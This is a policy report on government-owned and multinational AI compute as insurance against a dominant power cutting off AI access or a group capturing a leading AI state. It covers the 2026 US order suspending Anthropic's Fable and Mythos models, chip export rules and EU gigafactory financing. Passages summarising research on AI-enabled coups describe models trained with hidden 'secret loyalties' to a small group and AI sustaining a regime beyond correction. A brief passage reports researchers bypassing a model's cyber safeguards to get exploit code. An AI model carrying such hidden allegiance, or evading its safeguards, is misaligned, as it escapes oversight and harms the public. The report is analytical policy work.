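# Sovereign and multinational public compute as insurance against capture of AI by one country

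## Public compute and the risk it might insure against

Public compute is processing capacity for artificial intelligence (AI) that one or more governments own, fund or have a contractual right to use for public purposes. It ranges from research supercomputers to data centres that cost billions. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that by 2026 most G20 countries had a budget line for their own AI capacity.

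Governments spend on public compute for several reasons, including industrial policy, support for national languages, and protection. The firms that build the strongest AI models are American or Chinese, so two governments can decide who else may use them. In June 2026, a US export order led the developer Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models worldwide. A worse possibility is that a small group takes over one of those two states and uses AI to stay in power. Public compute in other countries might insure against either a loss of access or such a takeover, depending on what the machines can do and who can switch them off.

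### Chips, training and weights

Analysts count compute in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP, short for floating-point operations). The chips are accelerators, which do far more simple calculations at once than an ordinary processor. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the best known come from the American firm Nvidia. New chips are much faster than old ones, so a raw chip count is misleading. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* therefore converts everything into "H100 equivalents", each equal to the peak performance of one Nvidia H100.

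A model like the one behind ChatGPT consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that applies them to whatever the user types. Training sets the weights. The model predicts the next fragment of a text, the software measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and the cycle repeats over trillions of fragments. Inference is the use of the finished model, during which the weights do not change.

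A model's weights are stored in computer files, and anyone with the files and enough accelerators can run the model without its developer's help. Developers of closed models keep the weights private and sell access over the internet, while developers of open-weight models publish them. If a supplier disappears, a ministry that rented a closed model loses it, but a ministry that downloaded an open-weight model still has the version it downloaded.

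The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) from the USCC, a US congressional commission on China, defines frontier models as the most capable available at a given time. A country that built one and then stopped developing new ones would soon have a model that no longer met this definition.

Frontier training needs so many chips because it involves an enormous number of operations and has to finish in a reasonable time. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* includes an example with about 3.7 million GPUs, which together could perform 2 × 10²² operations per second at their peak. If training achieved 30 per cent of that peak, a run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations, a hundred times larger than the one behind xAI's Grok 4, would take about 100 days. On the same assumptions, 100,000 of these chips would need about ten years, and one chip would need roughly a million years.

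The chips have to exchange results constantly during training because they are all adjusting the same model. This takes very fast links and software that keeps thousands of chips synchronised. The chips can be in different buildings, and in Epoch AI's example, 4,800 km of fibre-optic cable joins the sites. But they have to work as one machine for months, so a government that owns the same number of chips in scattered, unconnected data centres can't train the same model with them.

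Developers have been able to use fewer chips by training for longer, but IFP, a think tank in Washington, expects them to reach the limits of that approach soon. Training clusters have already grown, from 800 GPUs for a Google system in 2016 to 16,384 H100s for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 (Rahman, *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*). OpenAI's GPT-4 originally took 90 to 100 days to train. By December 2025, a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 runs of that size every month (Lee, 2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*).

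Inference is much easier for a country to provide than training, because its cost rises with the number of users and the work can be spread over many modest sites. Training a model costs the same whether it ends up with a thousand users or a billion. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) bases its case for pooling on this contrast. A reserve of public compute could therefore be quite useful for running models even if it could not train a new one at the frontier.

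### Public, sovereign and multinational

"Sovereign", "multinational" and "public" describe different things, and one data centre can be all three. "Public" describes who pays for the compute or who has a right to use it. India's government, for example, has made 34,381 GPUs available through its public IndiaAI Mission, but the machines belong to companies. Syed, Silaghi and colleagues (2026) note in *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* that 14 cloud service providers hold them.

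Compute is sovereign to the extent that a state can direct it under its own law. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, treat sovereignty as a continuum, which seems right, since a state's control can differ across the site, the operator and the chips. Saudi Arabia's state-backed company HUMAIN builds in the country and answers to Saudi owners. But its accelerators are American, and Woodward and Rogoyski list US technology governance among its remaining dependencies. Few countries can avoid relying on foreign chips, because American firms design most advanced AI chips and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them.

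Several governments jointly fund multinational compute. For example, the EU and Germany together paid for JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany with about 24,000 GPUs. Because Germany is the host state, its courts and police have physical reach over a machine that other countries helped to buy.

The likely buyers of all three are the middle powers, countries with money and AI talent but no frontier developer of their own. Abecassis and colleagues prefer the term "bridge powers". *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats France and Canada as borderline cases, because the French firm Mistral and the Canadian firm Cohere train general-purpose models, though with too little compute to count as frontier developers.

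### Cut-off and capture

In a cut-off, a dominant power withdraws models, chips or services from other countries. A dominant power is a state whose government can decide who else may use frontier AI or the hardware behind it. That government may be democratic and acting within its own law. It may also reverse the decision, since its courts still function, voters can remove it, and its AI companies lose foreign revenue while the cut-off lasts.

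Capture is a takeover by a group that uses its control of AI to keep power and escape correction. The group might be a head of state with a few loyal officials, a set of generals, or the executives of an AI company. At home, it could use AI for surveillance and propaganda, and to replace officials who refuse orders. Abroad, it could use AI for cyberattacks or military pressure. It could also cut off other countries' access to AI, and after a capture nobody inside the country would have the power to reverse that decision.

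Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that such a takeover could be very hard to undo. Even a dictator today depends on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can all refuse to cooperate. Once AI systems do their jobs and obey one person, refusals and strikes do the ruler little harm, and the ruler can discard even the allies who helped in the coup. Very rapid AI progress might also give the leading country such an advantage that whoever controls that country effectively controls the rest of the world, and AI systems that went on pursuing the ruler's goals could preserve the regime indefinitely. But if the coup leaders hold only one state, actors outside it could still keep the regime from becoming permanent, a qualification that matters a great deal for public compute. The argument concerns AI that surpasses top human experts in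 fields such as weapons development and cyber offence, and much of it also assumes that governments and armies already use such systems widely.

A cut-off has already happened, but no group has yet used AI to capture a leading AI state, so the case for insuring against capture has to rest on reasoning about what the technology would permit.

The same reserve can protect against one event but not the other. Suppose five middle powers jointly own 50,000 accelerators in a European data centre, and an American developer has licensed them a copy of the weights of a strong model. The US government then bars foreigners from the newest models for four months. The five countries lose access to those models, but their hospitals and cyber defenders can keep using the slightly older licensed copy until the dispute ends.

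Now suppose that the developer's chief executive had secretly trained the model to serve a small group, and that this group takes over the US government. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar call such hidden allegiance a secret loyalty and expect it to be hard to detect. The five countries would then be running the usurpers' model in their own ministries, on chips that only the usurpers' suppliers can replace. Switching to a model without the secret loyalty would still leave them dependent on those suppliers, and the regime's own systems would pull further ahead every month.

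### The insurance comparison

If public compute is treated as insurance, the premium is the cost of chips, buildings, electricity and engineers. This cost recurs because accelerators lose their value quickly as faster ones appear. The insured event is either a cut-off from AI or the capture of AI by one country, and a programme can cover the first without covering the second. The payout is access to AI when other access has gone, which could range from a chatbot for civil servants to the capacity to train new models. Whether the insurance is worth buying depends on how likely the event is and how large the loss would be.

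A country could instead reduce its exposure by using less foreign AI. Abecassis and colleagues think a state that does this avoids depending on American or Chinese systems but becomes weak, because others pull ahead of it economically and militarily. Insurance is attractive because it lets a country use the best foreign models while keeping some AI capacity of its own in case it loses access to them.

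A fallback works as insurance only if it remains available when the main supply is cut off. The United States kept the ability to deny the GPS signal in a crisis, and Europe, despite decades of alliance with Washington, paid for its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, which would keep transmitting if GPS were cut off. Fallbacks in AI are less independent. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how some states have treated Chinese open-weight models as insurance against American leverage, although Beijing could stop its firms from releasing the next generation. In July 2026, Washington was also reported to be considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. If the US began to regulate which foreign models its allies may use, a country's main supplier and its fallback could both depend on the US government. Woodward and Rogoyski advise keeping lawfully obtained weights, and the machines to run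 them, instead of relying on continued access to downloads.

The comparison with insurance has limits. Fire insurance doesn't make fires less likely, but a credible reserve might discourage a cut-off by making the threat less useful. A large shared AI laboratory might also create a new danger by becoming a target for seizure. And a reserve can be useful even if no cut-off happens. Abecassis and colleagues point out that if AI progress stalls, the infrastructure still serves national priorities.

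Four tests follow from the comparison, and a programme can do well on one while failing another.

First, there has to be enough public compute to cover the loss. In a cut-off of a few months, countries would need enough inference to keep essential services going. If a capture lasted for years, they would need much more, probably including the ability to keep training, since a frozen model would fall further behind the regime's every year. Woodward and Rogoyski call a trailing capability "a floor, not parity", which may be enough for a short emergency.

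Public compute also needs to be independent of the dominant power. Putting a site on home soil isn't enough if a foreign company operates it or a foreign government can block its spare parts. Abecassis and colleagues warn that foreign compute providers could cut off access, insert vulnerabilities or manipulate how a model behaves. They acknowledge, though, that their own plan assumes continued access to advanced hardware, much of it from American companies. That dependence is tolerable in a short cut-off, because installed chips keep working for as long as their owners can maintain them, but it may be decisive in a long one.

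A reserve must also resist takeover from within. A facility powerful enough to offset a captured superpower could tempt its own director or host state to seize it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that a single centralised AI project would raise the risk of a coup, partly because no outsider would have the expertise to check its systems for secret loyalties. They had an American project in mind, but their reasoning does not depend on the project being American. A modest facility that only runs published models would be much less tempting to seize, so a reserve needs stronger protections against takeover as it becomes more able to offset a captured superpower.

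Readiness is the last requirement, and probably the easiest to neglect. The June 2026 order took effect within days. Construction is far slower. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes the speed of the largest sites as extraordinary, and they still take up to two years to go from empty land to operation. A facility that has been funded but not built therefore offers no protection when the event comes. One that is already running might not help either, if commercial customers have booked every chip and nobody has settled whose work stops first, or if the staff have never loaded and tested the fallback model.

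## How a dominant government can cut other countries off

A government can deprive other countries of AI by blocking access to models, stopping chip exports, giving orders to the companies that run data centres, or threatening a country's trade and defence ties. The United States has most of this power, although China could stop its companies from releasing future models abroad. The methods work at very different speeds. In June 2026 an American order took two models offline within hours, while a chip embargo would do most of its damage over several years.

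### Access to models

Most users of a closed model reach it over the internet, so a government with authority over the developer can cut off users in any country without taking any action there.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable was the general product, with strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Three days later, at 5:21 pm Washington time, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. This requirement covered everyone abroad and foreigners in the US without permanent residence, including some Anthropic employees. Officials gave the company 90 minutes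 to take the models down, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026).

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, Americans included. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised customers that its other models would stay available. A foreign ministry that had been using Fable could therefore move to an older Claude model or to a competitor's. That is a modest loss for someone who wants a document summarised, but it was worse for companies that had built Fable into their operations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that some stopped mid-task.

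The instrument was an "is-informed" letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says this lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, tell one company confidentially that it needs a licence for something. BIS doesn't have to publish a draft or invite comments first, so the requirement can apply the same evening. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Just Security points out, but had never used one to control access to an AI model.

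Lawyers disagreed about whether it could. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies, and a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Yet the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. BIS had also told industry in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export, as long as they did not receive the code or the technology behind it.

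Commerce might answer that foreigners can extract a model's abilities by distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this unconvincing. Engineers can also reconstruct a program's source code from the finished version, with difficulty, but export law doesn't treat showing the finished program to a foreigner in the US as an export. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) was more sympathetic, because the regulations cover information needed to develop controlled items and some of a model's answers about cyberattacks might qualify. But Rozenshtein, too, saw no standard for when the government may do this.

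The legal doubts didn't help foreign users much. Anthropic objected to the order but obeyed it at once. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, only a week before the government lifted the controls. A country planning for a cut-off should probably assume that an order will take effect before judges consider it.

### The stated reasons and the settlement

Both sides agree that the dispute began with Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with compute. Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Rozenshtein, former White House AI adviser David Sacks called the result a usable cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. *Scoop* reports that an official told Axios the model had to stay locked, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences.

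Anthropic's account is much less alarming. It says the researchers got Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Weaker models that Anthropic tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. The government's worry was still reasonable. Anthropic itself says Mythos can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model, so a bypass that gave Fable's users those abilities would have been serious. Anthropic's published evidence suggests that this bypass didn't give users those abilities.

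Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. In a letter reported by Fortune (2026), he cited "significant progress" and allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos to certain trusted partners. The exemption also covered those partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day with a new filter. The filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before.

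According to the Atlantic Council's account of the final letter, Anthropic's promises in return included coordinating with the government on future models, reporting malicious activity, and restricting Mythos to approved American organisations. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* notes that Commerce can withdraw access again whenever it thinks this appropriate.

A government may be able to restrict foreign access without a formal order. On the day Lutnick relaxed the controls on Mythos, another developer announced that it would at first release its new models only to a small group of partners, because the government had asked it to. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm, reports the same arrangement for OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A delayed release attracts much less attention than a shutdown, since foreign customers don't lose anything they already had. But the effect is similar for a country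 that needs the newest model for cyber defence.

Politicians in allied countries criticized the June order. Woodward and Rogoyski say the French president publicly warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. CEPA, a think tank, quotes the European Parliament member Aura Salla, who objected to "access that can be switched off overnight by a foreign government" and wanted Europe to build its own frontier AI. A minister from the United Arab Emirates told Axios that trusted partners should help design such controls instead of having them imposed.

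European officials nevertheless kept asking for American models. The European Commission was still negotiating for access to Mythos in July and had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. At the G7 summit in France, Lutnick proposed giving "trusted partners" privileged access to the newest models. Those countries would be less likely to lose access suddenly, but Washington would decide which ones qualified and could drop any of them at any time.

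### What the June order showed about capture

The June 2026 controls lasted 18 days under a US government that nobody had captured. Anthropic disputed the order in public, Bloomberg published the letter, and a customer went to court. Rozenshtein had expected the government to want a quick settlement because a long ban could damage confidence in the American AI industry. A group that had seized power would try to remove those pressures, so the June cut-off is weak evidence of how long one would last after a capture.

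The episode shows that, under existing law, a few officials can cause a worldwide shutdown without a vote in Congress, published criteria, or the company's agreement. People who took over the executive branch would inherit this power.

There were some signs of political motive. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the June order. The government reportedly had no plans to control rival models with comparable cyber abilities. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that people should scrutinise access restrictions for their effect on democratic accountability as well as on technical grounds. That seems right, although these signs are fairly weak evidence of anything like capture. A government could single out one company because of a grudge, a specific report about its product,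 or both.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that Anthropic has changed its privacy policy so that it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. If the company can tell foreigners from Americans next time, it could comply by cutting off only foreigners. American customers would keep their service, so the government would face less pressure at home to back down.

### Weights that have already left

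Taking back a model's weights is much harder than closing an online service. Once a foreign data centre holds the files, it can run them regardless of what Washington later decides. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with encryption in the 1990s. The US government classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, but the knowledge spread through academic papers and free software, and by 2000 the government had largely given up.

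The government's best chance to cut other countries off from a closed model comes before the developer sends a copy abroad. The Biden administration tried to use that chance in January 2025 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion rule. The rule put the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, under export control for the first time. xAI's Grok 4 was trained with about five times as many operations.

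The rule could also have affected laboratories outside the US. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), BIS added a "foreign direct product" rule for these weights. Such rules extend American export law to products made abroad with American technology. A public laboratory in Europe that trained a large closed model on American chips might have needed the US government's permission to share it with a partner country.

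BIS has since removed the classification for model weights, so no general rule of this kind applies. It could still send an is-informed letter to a developer about to license a copy of its weights to a foreign government. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export law, so such a letter would be easier to defend in court than the one about Fable. A reserve that depends on a licensed American model therefore needs to have the weights before a crisis begins.

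### Chips

The AI Diffusion rule also covered chips, and sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies received preferential access, countries under a US arms embargo could get almost nothing, and everyone else faced caps on how much computing power they could import.

The rule made an exception for small orders. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* puts the limit at 26.9 million units of total processing performance per buyer per year. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit was roughly 1,700 H100s a year. A university could have done a lot with that, but it would have needed about 14 years to buy as many chips as the JUPITER supercomputer has (24,000).

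In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that Commerce had not taken the steps needed to rescind the rule and that it was still legally in effect. BIS formally rescinded it only in November 2026, so the worldwide licensing system for chips stayed in the regulations for eighteen months without being enforced.

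The replacement took effect on 19 November 2026. Under *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, as they already did for China and some other countries. BIS says these five countries have an unusually high risk that buyers will pass the chips on to someone else. The licence requirement lets officials approve, delay or refuse each shipment.

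This rule exempts American companies from the licence if they report their shipments. An American firm's data centre in Brazil can therefore import chips more easily than the Brazilian government's can, which pushes Brazil towards compute that it doesn't control. The Commerce Secretary can add any country to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. None of the five countries on it is an EU member, but the procedure doesn't exempt allies.

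Buying chips from a factory in Taiwan doesn't avoid the problem. The foreign direct product rule for advanced chips puts many foreign-made chips under American law because their makers rely on American technology. The AI Diffusion rule extended it to chips going anywhere in the world, as the law firm King & Spalding explained at the time. BIS kept this extension when it rescinded the rest of that framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Most allies can buy these chips without a licence today, but Washington already has the jurisdiction to require one.

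A country could design its own accelerator, but it would probably still rely on factories in Taiwan or South Korea to make it. American rules require those factories to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless they show otherwise. The November rule left fewer ways to rebut this presumption when the designer is in a country that needs a licence.

### What an embargo does to an installed machine

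Export law covers shipments, transfers and the sharing of technology. An accelerator already installed in a data centre needs no licence to keep running, and it can run without contact with its manufacturer. The staff also keep the software they have installed, so users of a public data centre might notice no change on the first day of an embargo.

Export controls can make an existing facility hard to maintain. When a circuit board fails, the replacement is a new export. Controls on advanced chips also cover associated software and technology, so an American manufacturer might need a licence to send a security update or help a customer diagnose a fault. Without updates, the old software would still work, but its known weaknesses would accumulate at a time when the facility might be an attractive target for cyberattacks.

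In the earlier example, five middle powers jointly own 50,000 accelerators. Suppose each chip lasts five years and the countries have bought 10,000 a year, so the chips' ages are evenly spread. Then an embargo stops all replacements.

| Time since the embargo began | Working accelerators | Share of the original number |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | about 46,700 | 93% |
| 1 year | 40,000 | 80% |
| 2 years | 30,000 | 60% |
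| 4 years | 10,000 | 20% |
| 5 years | 0 | 0% |

The five-year life is an assumption. Engineers could probably extend it by running chips more gently and taking parts from broken machines, but chips could also fail sooner than expected. How long the reserve lasts also depends on when the owners bought the chips. If they had bought all 50,000 at once, a year before the embargo, they would keep the whole reserve for four years, and then the chips would fail at about the same time. If they had bought them four years before the embargo, the reserve would last one year.

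Meanwhile, frontier costs would keep rising, by a factor of between 2 and 3.5 every year according to Woodward and Rogoyski. At the slowest of those rates, the leaders would be spending four times as much after two years. A reserve with 60 per cent of its chips left would then be 15 per cent of its original size relative to the frontier. The actual share would be lower, because each dollar also buys more computation over time.

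An embargo of several years would therefore end any attempt to keep training competitive models, and eventually it would threaten inference too.

### Companies that run the data centres

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) separates control over compute into three layers: the territory where the site is located, the nationality of the company that operates it, and the nationality of the firm that supplies the accelerators. A data centre near Frankfurt could have an American operator and an American accelerator supplier. The US government could then send orders to the operator's headquarters, even though Germany could send police to the building.

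American law often applies to US companies even when they operate abroad. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires US providers to hand over data they control, even if they store it in another country. Sanctions can stop services altogether, and the Treasury's measures against Russia already cover some cloud services. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost access to his Microsoft email account after the US sanctioned him. Microsoft said it had not stopped its services to the court itself. The case involved one person's email, but it shows how an American company may respond when a customer in an allied country comes under US sanctions.

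An order to an operator could take effect as quickly as the order to Anthropic did, because administrators can close accounts remotely. A government that rents capacity from an American cloud firm may be left with only its own backups. If it owns the chips and has only hired an American company to run them, it could bring in new staff, if they have the passwords and know how to operate the system. The host state could also order the company to continue. The company would then have to break one country's law or the other's, and an American firm with most of its assets and executives in the US would probably obey Washington.

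Using a local operator avoids that problem, but some American law still applies. The November 2026 rule also covers data centres outside the US that sell remote access to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS counts linked data centres together. If a data centre starts providing more than this after receiving its chips, its owner or operator needs an American licence. Facilities that were already doing so had 90 days to get one or face restrictions on future exports.

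The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presents the measure as a way to stop Chinese companies from renting chips that they cannot buy. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the measure as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. The method reaches beyond that narrow purpose. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) says the rule materially narrows the old principle that export controls don't apply to cloud computing. Even if a European government owns a data centre, staffs it with Europeans and puts it on European soil, American officials will still claim a say over some of its customers because of the chips inside.

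Washington can enforce the claim more easily before an embargo than after one. A facility operator that expects to buy American chips next year has a strong reason to comply. If Washington has already stopped all deliveries, it has lost most of that leverage, though it could still impose fines or sanctions.

### Pressure through trade and defence

Washington can also put pressure on governments directly, without relying on companies to comply. In the November rule, BIS warns countries that tolerate evasion of the chip controls that they may face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a worse status in the export-control system. A government under this threat has to decide whether its public compute is worth a trade dispute.

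This kind of pressure is slow, and equipment a country has already installed keeps working. The pressure may have its main effect before a reserve is built, by persuading a government not to build one, to buy American equipment, or to let an American company operate the reserve. Allies that depend on the US for military security are especially vulnerable, and pressure on one member of a coalition might stall a shared project.

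Governments are still cooperating with Washington. In late June 2026, while Fable was still offline, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supply chains for AI and critical minerals. Axios quotes an executive at the Canadian AI firm Cohere who expects governments to join Pax Silica, work with American technology where they can and build alternatives where they can't. Membership might make the US less likely to cut a country off, because doing so would risk supplies the US wants. It could also tie members more closely to the supplier they are trying to insure against. The EU's letters of intent with American chip firms may likewise tie its planned gigafactories to American suppliers.

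Europe had a similar experience with Galileo, its alternative to GPS. The US deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000. In December 2001, the US deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, wrote to European defence ministers to object to Galileo, partly because its proposed signals could interfere with military GPS. Europe went ahead but agreed in 2004 to change the signals. Russia revived its own system, GLONASS, and China built BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that these alternatives cost tens of billions of dollars in total, and conclude that a powerful state's assurances never fully satisfy even its friends.

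They think AI assurances are even less credible, because private firms with obligations to shareholders and creditors control the models. An alternative is also harder to maintain for AI than for GPS. Galileo began its first public services in December 2016, about 15 years after Wolfowitz's letter, and the delay did not make it obsolete. A satellite that gives an accurate position one year will usually do so the next, and an ordinary phone can use GPS and Galileo together. A model that was at the frontier when construction of a public laboratory began would be far behind by the time the laboratory opened, and the laboratory would need new chips every few years to narrow the gap.

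## The European Union's AI gigafactories

The European Union plans to support up to seven very large AI data centres, which it calls AI gigafactories. Private companies would build and run them, and governments would buy time on the machines. By early December 2026 nobody had won a contract to build one, and the deadline for bids had moved several times.

### What Europe already has

The EU and participating countries buy supercomputers together through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU). EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) lists 12 supercomputers that the body has deployed so far. EuroHPC JU also oversees 19 "AI factories", which give start-ups and small companies free help with AI as well as access to computing power, and 13 smaller "antennas".

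The most powerful AI factory is the JUPITER supercomputer, at the Jülich research centre in western Germany. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) use it as the yardstick for the gigafactories. JUPITER and the French machine Alice Recoque are Europe's first exascale systems, able to perform at least 10¹⁸ operations per second. JUPITER could run open-weight models for many ministries and hospitals, although researchers and companies from across Europe already share it. The EU's governments did not think it was enough for training, and the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), the law behind the gigafactories, describes even the most advanced AI factories as suited mainly to "middle-range AI models".

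No gigafactory will be ready in 2027. If the EU were cut off that year, it would have to rely on the AI factories and whatever its member states own.

### How public money becomes compute

The regulation took effect in January 2026. It lets EuroHPC JU support gigafactories, limits how much the EU may contribute, and requires member states to contribute at least as much as the EU does.

Eighteen member states then signed an agreement to buy compute jointly. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* lists the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, France and Poland as participants in Lot 1 of the tender, which covers medium-sized facilities. Eight other countries are contributing to that lot. Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain are in Lot 2, which covers large facilities. EuroHPC JU runs the competition and signs the contracts on behalf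 of all eighteen.

The bidders are consortia of companies, investors and public bodies. Spain's, for example, includes the national and Catalan governments, Banco Santander, the construction group ACS, Telefónica and the AI company Multiverse Computing, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026). A winning consortium raises the money, buys the chips, constructs the building and pays for electricity and staff. It has up to 18 months to get the facility running and pass a technical audit. The public buyers start paying only after the facility passes the audit, and they continue for five years.

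In return they receive hours on the machines and the software and support needed to use them. In a medium-sized facility, half of the public time initially goes to tools for building and training models, including direct access to the chips. The other half goes to ready-made services, such as a model that the operator has already installed and a ministry can use without its own engineers. In a large facility, the split is 60 to 40. The ready-made services could be very useful in a cut-off if the installed model still works without its developer's cooperation.

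The EU doesn't have to charge for its computing hours. Under the regulation, public bodies get them free, and so do small companies working on their own innovations. The EU may also give free hours to European projects that develop open frontier models. EuroHPC JU would choose these projects through a competition.

A training project of that kind might need most of a facility for months, and the public buyers have no firm right to that much capacity. Under the EuroHPC JU specifications, the operator is to provide a single large block of chips for exceptionally heavy work "on a best-efforts basis", by mutual agreement and alongside its commercial customers' jobs. A government that needed the whole machine in an emergency would have to negotiate for it or use its legal powers over the site.

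### Why the EU is buying time instead of machines

The regulation allowed the EU to support a gigafactory in two ways. The EU could pay upfront for part of the computing equipment, in which case EuroHPC JU would own a corresponding share of it for at least five years. Or the EU could sign an off-take contract, promising before the facility was built to buy some of its output. Wind farm developers often sell their electricity this way, because banks are more willing to lend to a project that already has a reliable customer.

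In guidance published before the call, EuroHPC JU said that each consortium could choose between the two models. The final call offers only the off-take contract. EuroHPC JU says it uses this model because of the size of the investment, which it estimates at €4–5 billion or more per facility. It wants industry to lead and the public sector to act only as a "strategic anchor customer", a large early buyer whose commitment makes the project less risky for everyone else.

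Under the off-take contract, taxpayers also won't have paid for the facility if it opens late or fails its audit. The contract spreads the cost over years, which helps governments with tight budgets. EuroHPC JU doesn't cite these advantages as reasons for dropping upfront payments, but they probably made the decision easier.

Money that arrives later is worth less to the builders. Suppose the EU buys €200 million of compute in five equal payments, one at the end of each year of operation, and the consortium pays 8 per cent a year for its capital. On opening day those payments are worth about €160 million to the consortium, which has already bought the chips. The earlier guidance would have raised the total to make up for this, but the final call fixes the maximum sums in advance.

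The choice also affects how good a reserve the gigafactories would be. Part-ownership would have given EuroHPC JU a claim on the machines. If the consortium later took them over, this claim would have included a right to further computing time in exchange for their remaining value. Under the off-take model, the public's access comes from a contract with a private operator that runs for at most six and a half years, including construction. After that, the governments have to buy computing time again.

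### The sums

The two lots differ in size and in how much the EU will pay.

| | Lot 1 (medium) | Lot 2 (large) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | up to 4 | up to 3 |
| EU money per project, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per project, second phase | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
| Minimum size, first phase (H100 equivalents) | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum size, second phase (H100 equivalents) | 75,000 | 100,000 |

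The EU will contribute up to €500 million to each of four projects and up to €1 billion to each of three others, for a total of up to €5 billion. Member states have to match the EU's contribution, which brings public funding to up to €10 billion. The European Commission hopes this public money will attract at least €20 billion of private investment.

Most of the EU's share is not yet certain. The current budget covers only the first phase, which costs €1 billion. The other €4 billion depends on the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, which governments and the European Parliament are still negotiating, and on the creation of a successor to EuroHPC JU. If that money does not come, the programme could stop at facilities with 25,000 or 40,000 H100 equivalents, and a medium-sized "gigafactory" would be about as big as JUPITER.

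Even if the budget is approved, the EU may not spend the full €5 billion. The regulation limits its contribution to 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment, so the equipment would have to cost €29.4 billion for the EU to spend that much. The Commission expects the whole programme to attract a little over €30 billion, which must also cover buildings and power connections. The EU could therefore reach its maximum only if nearly all the money went on computing equipment, or if total investment was well above the forecast.

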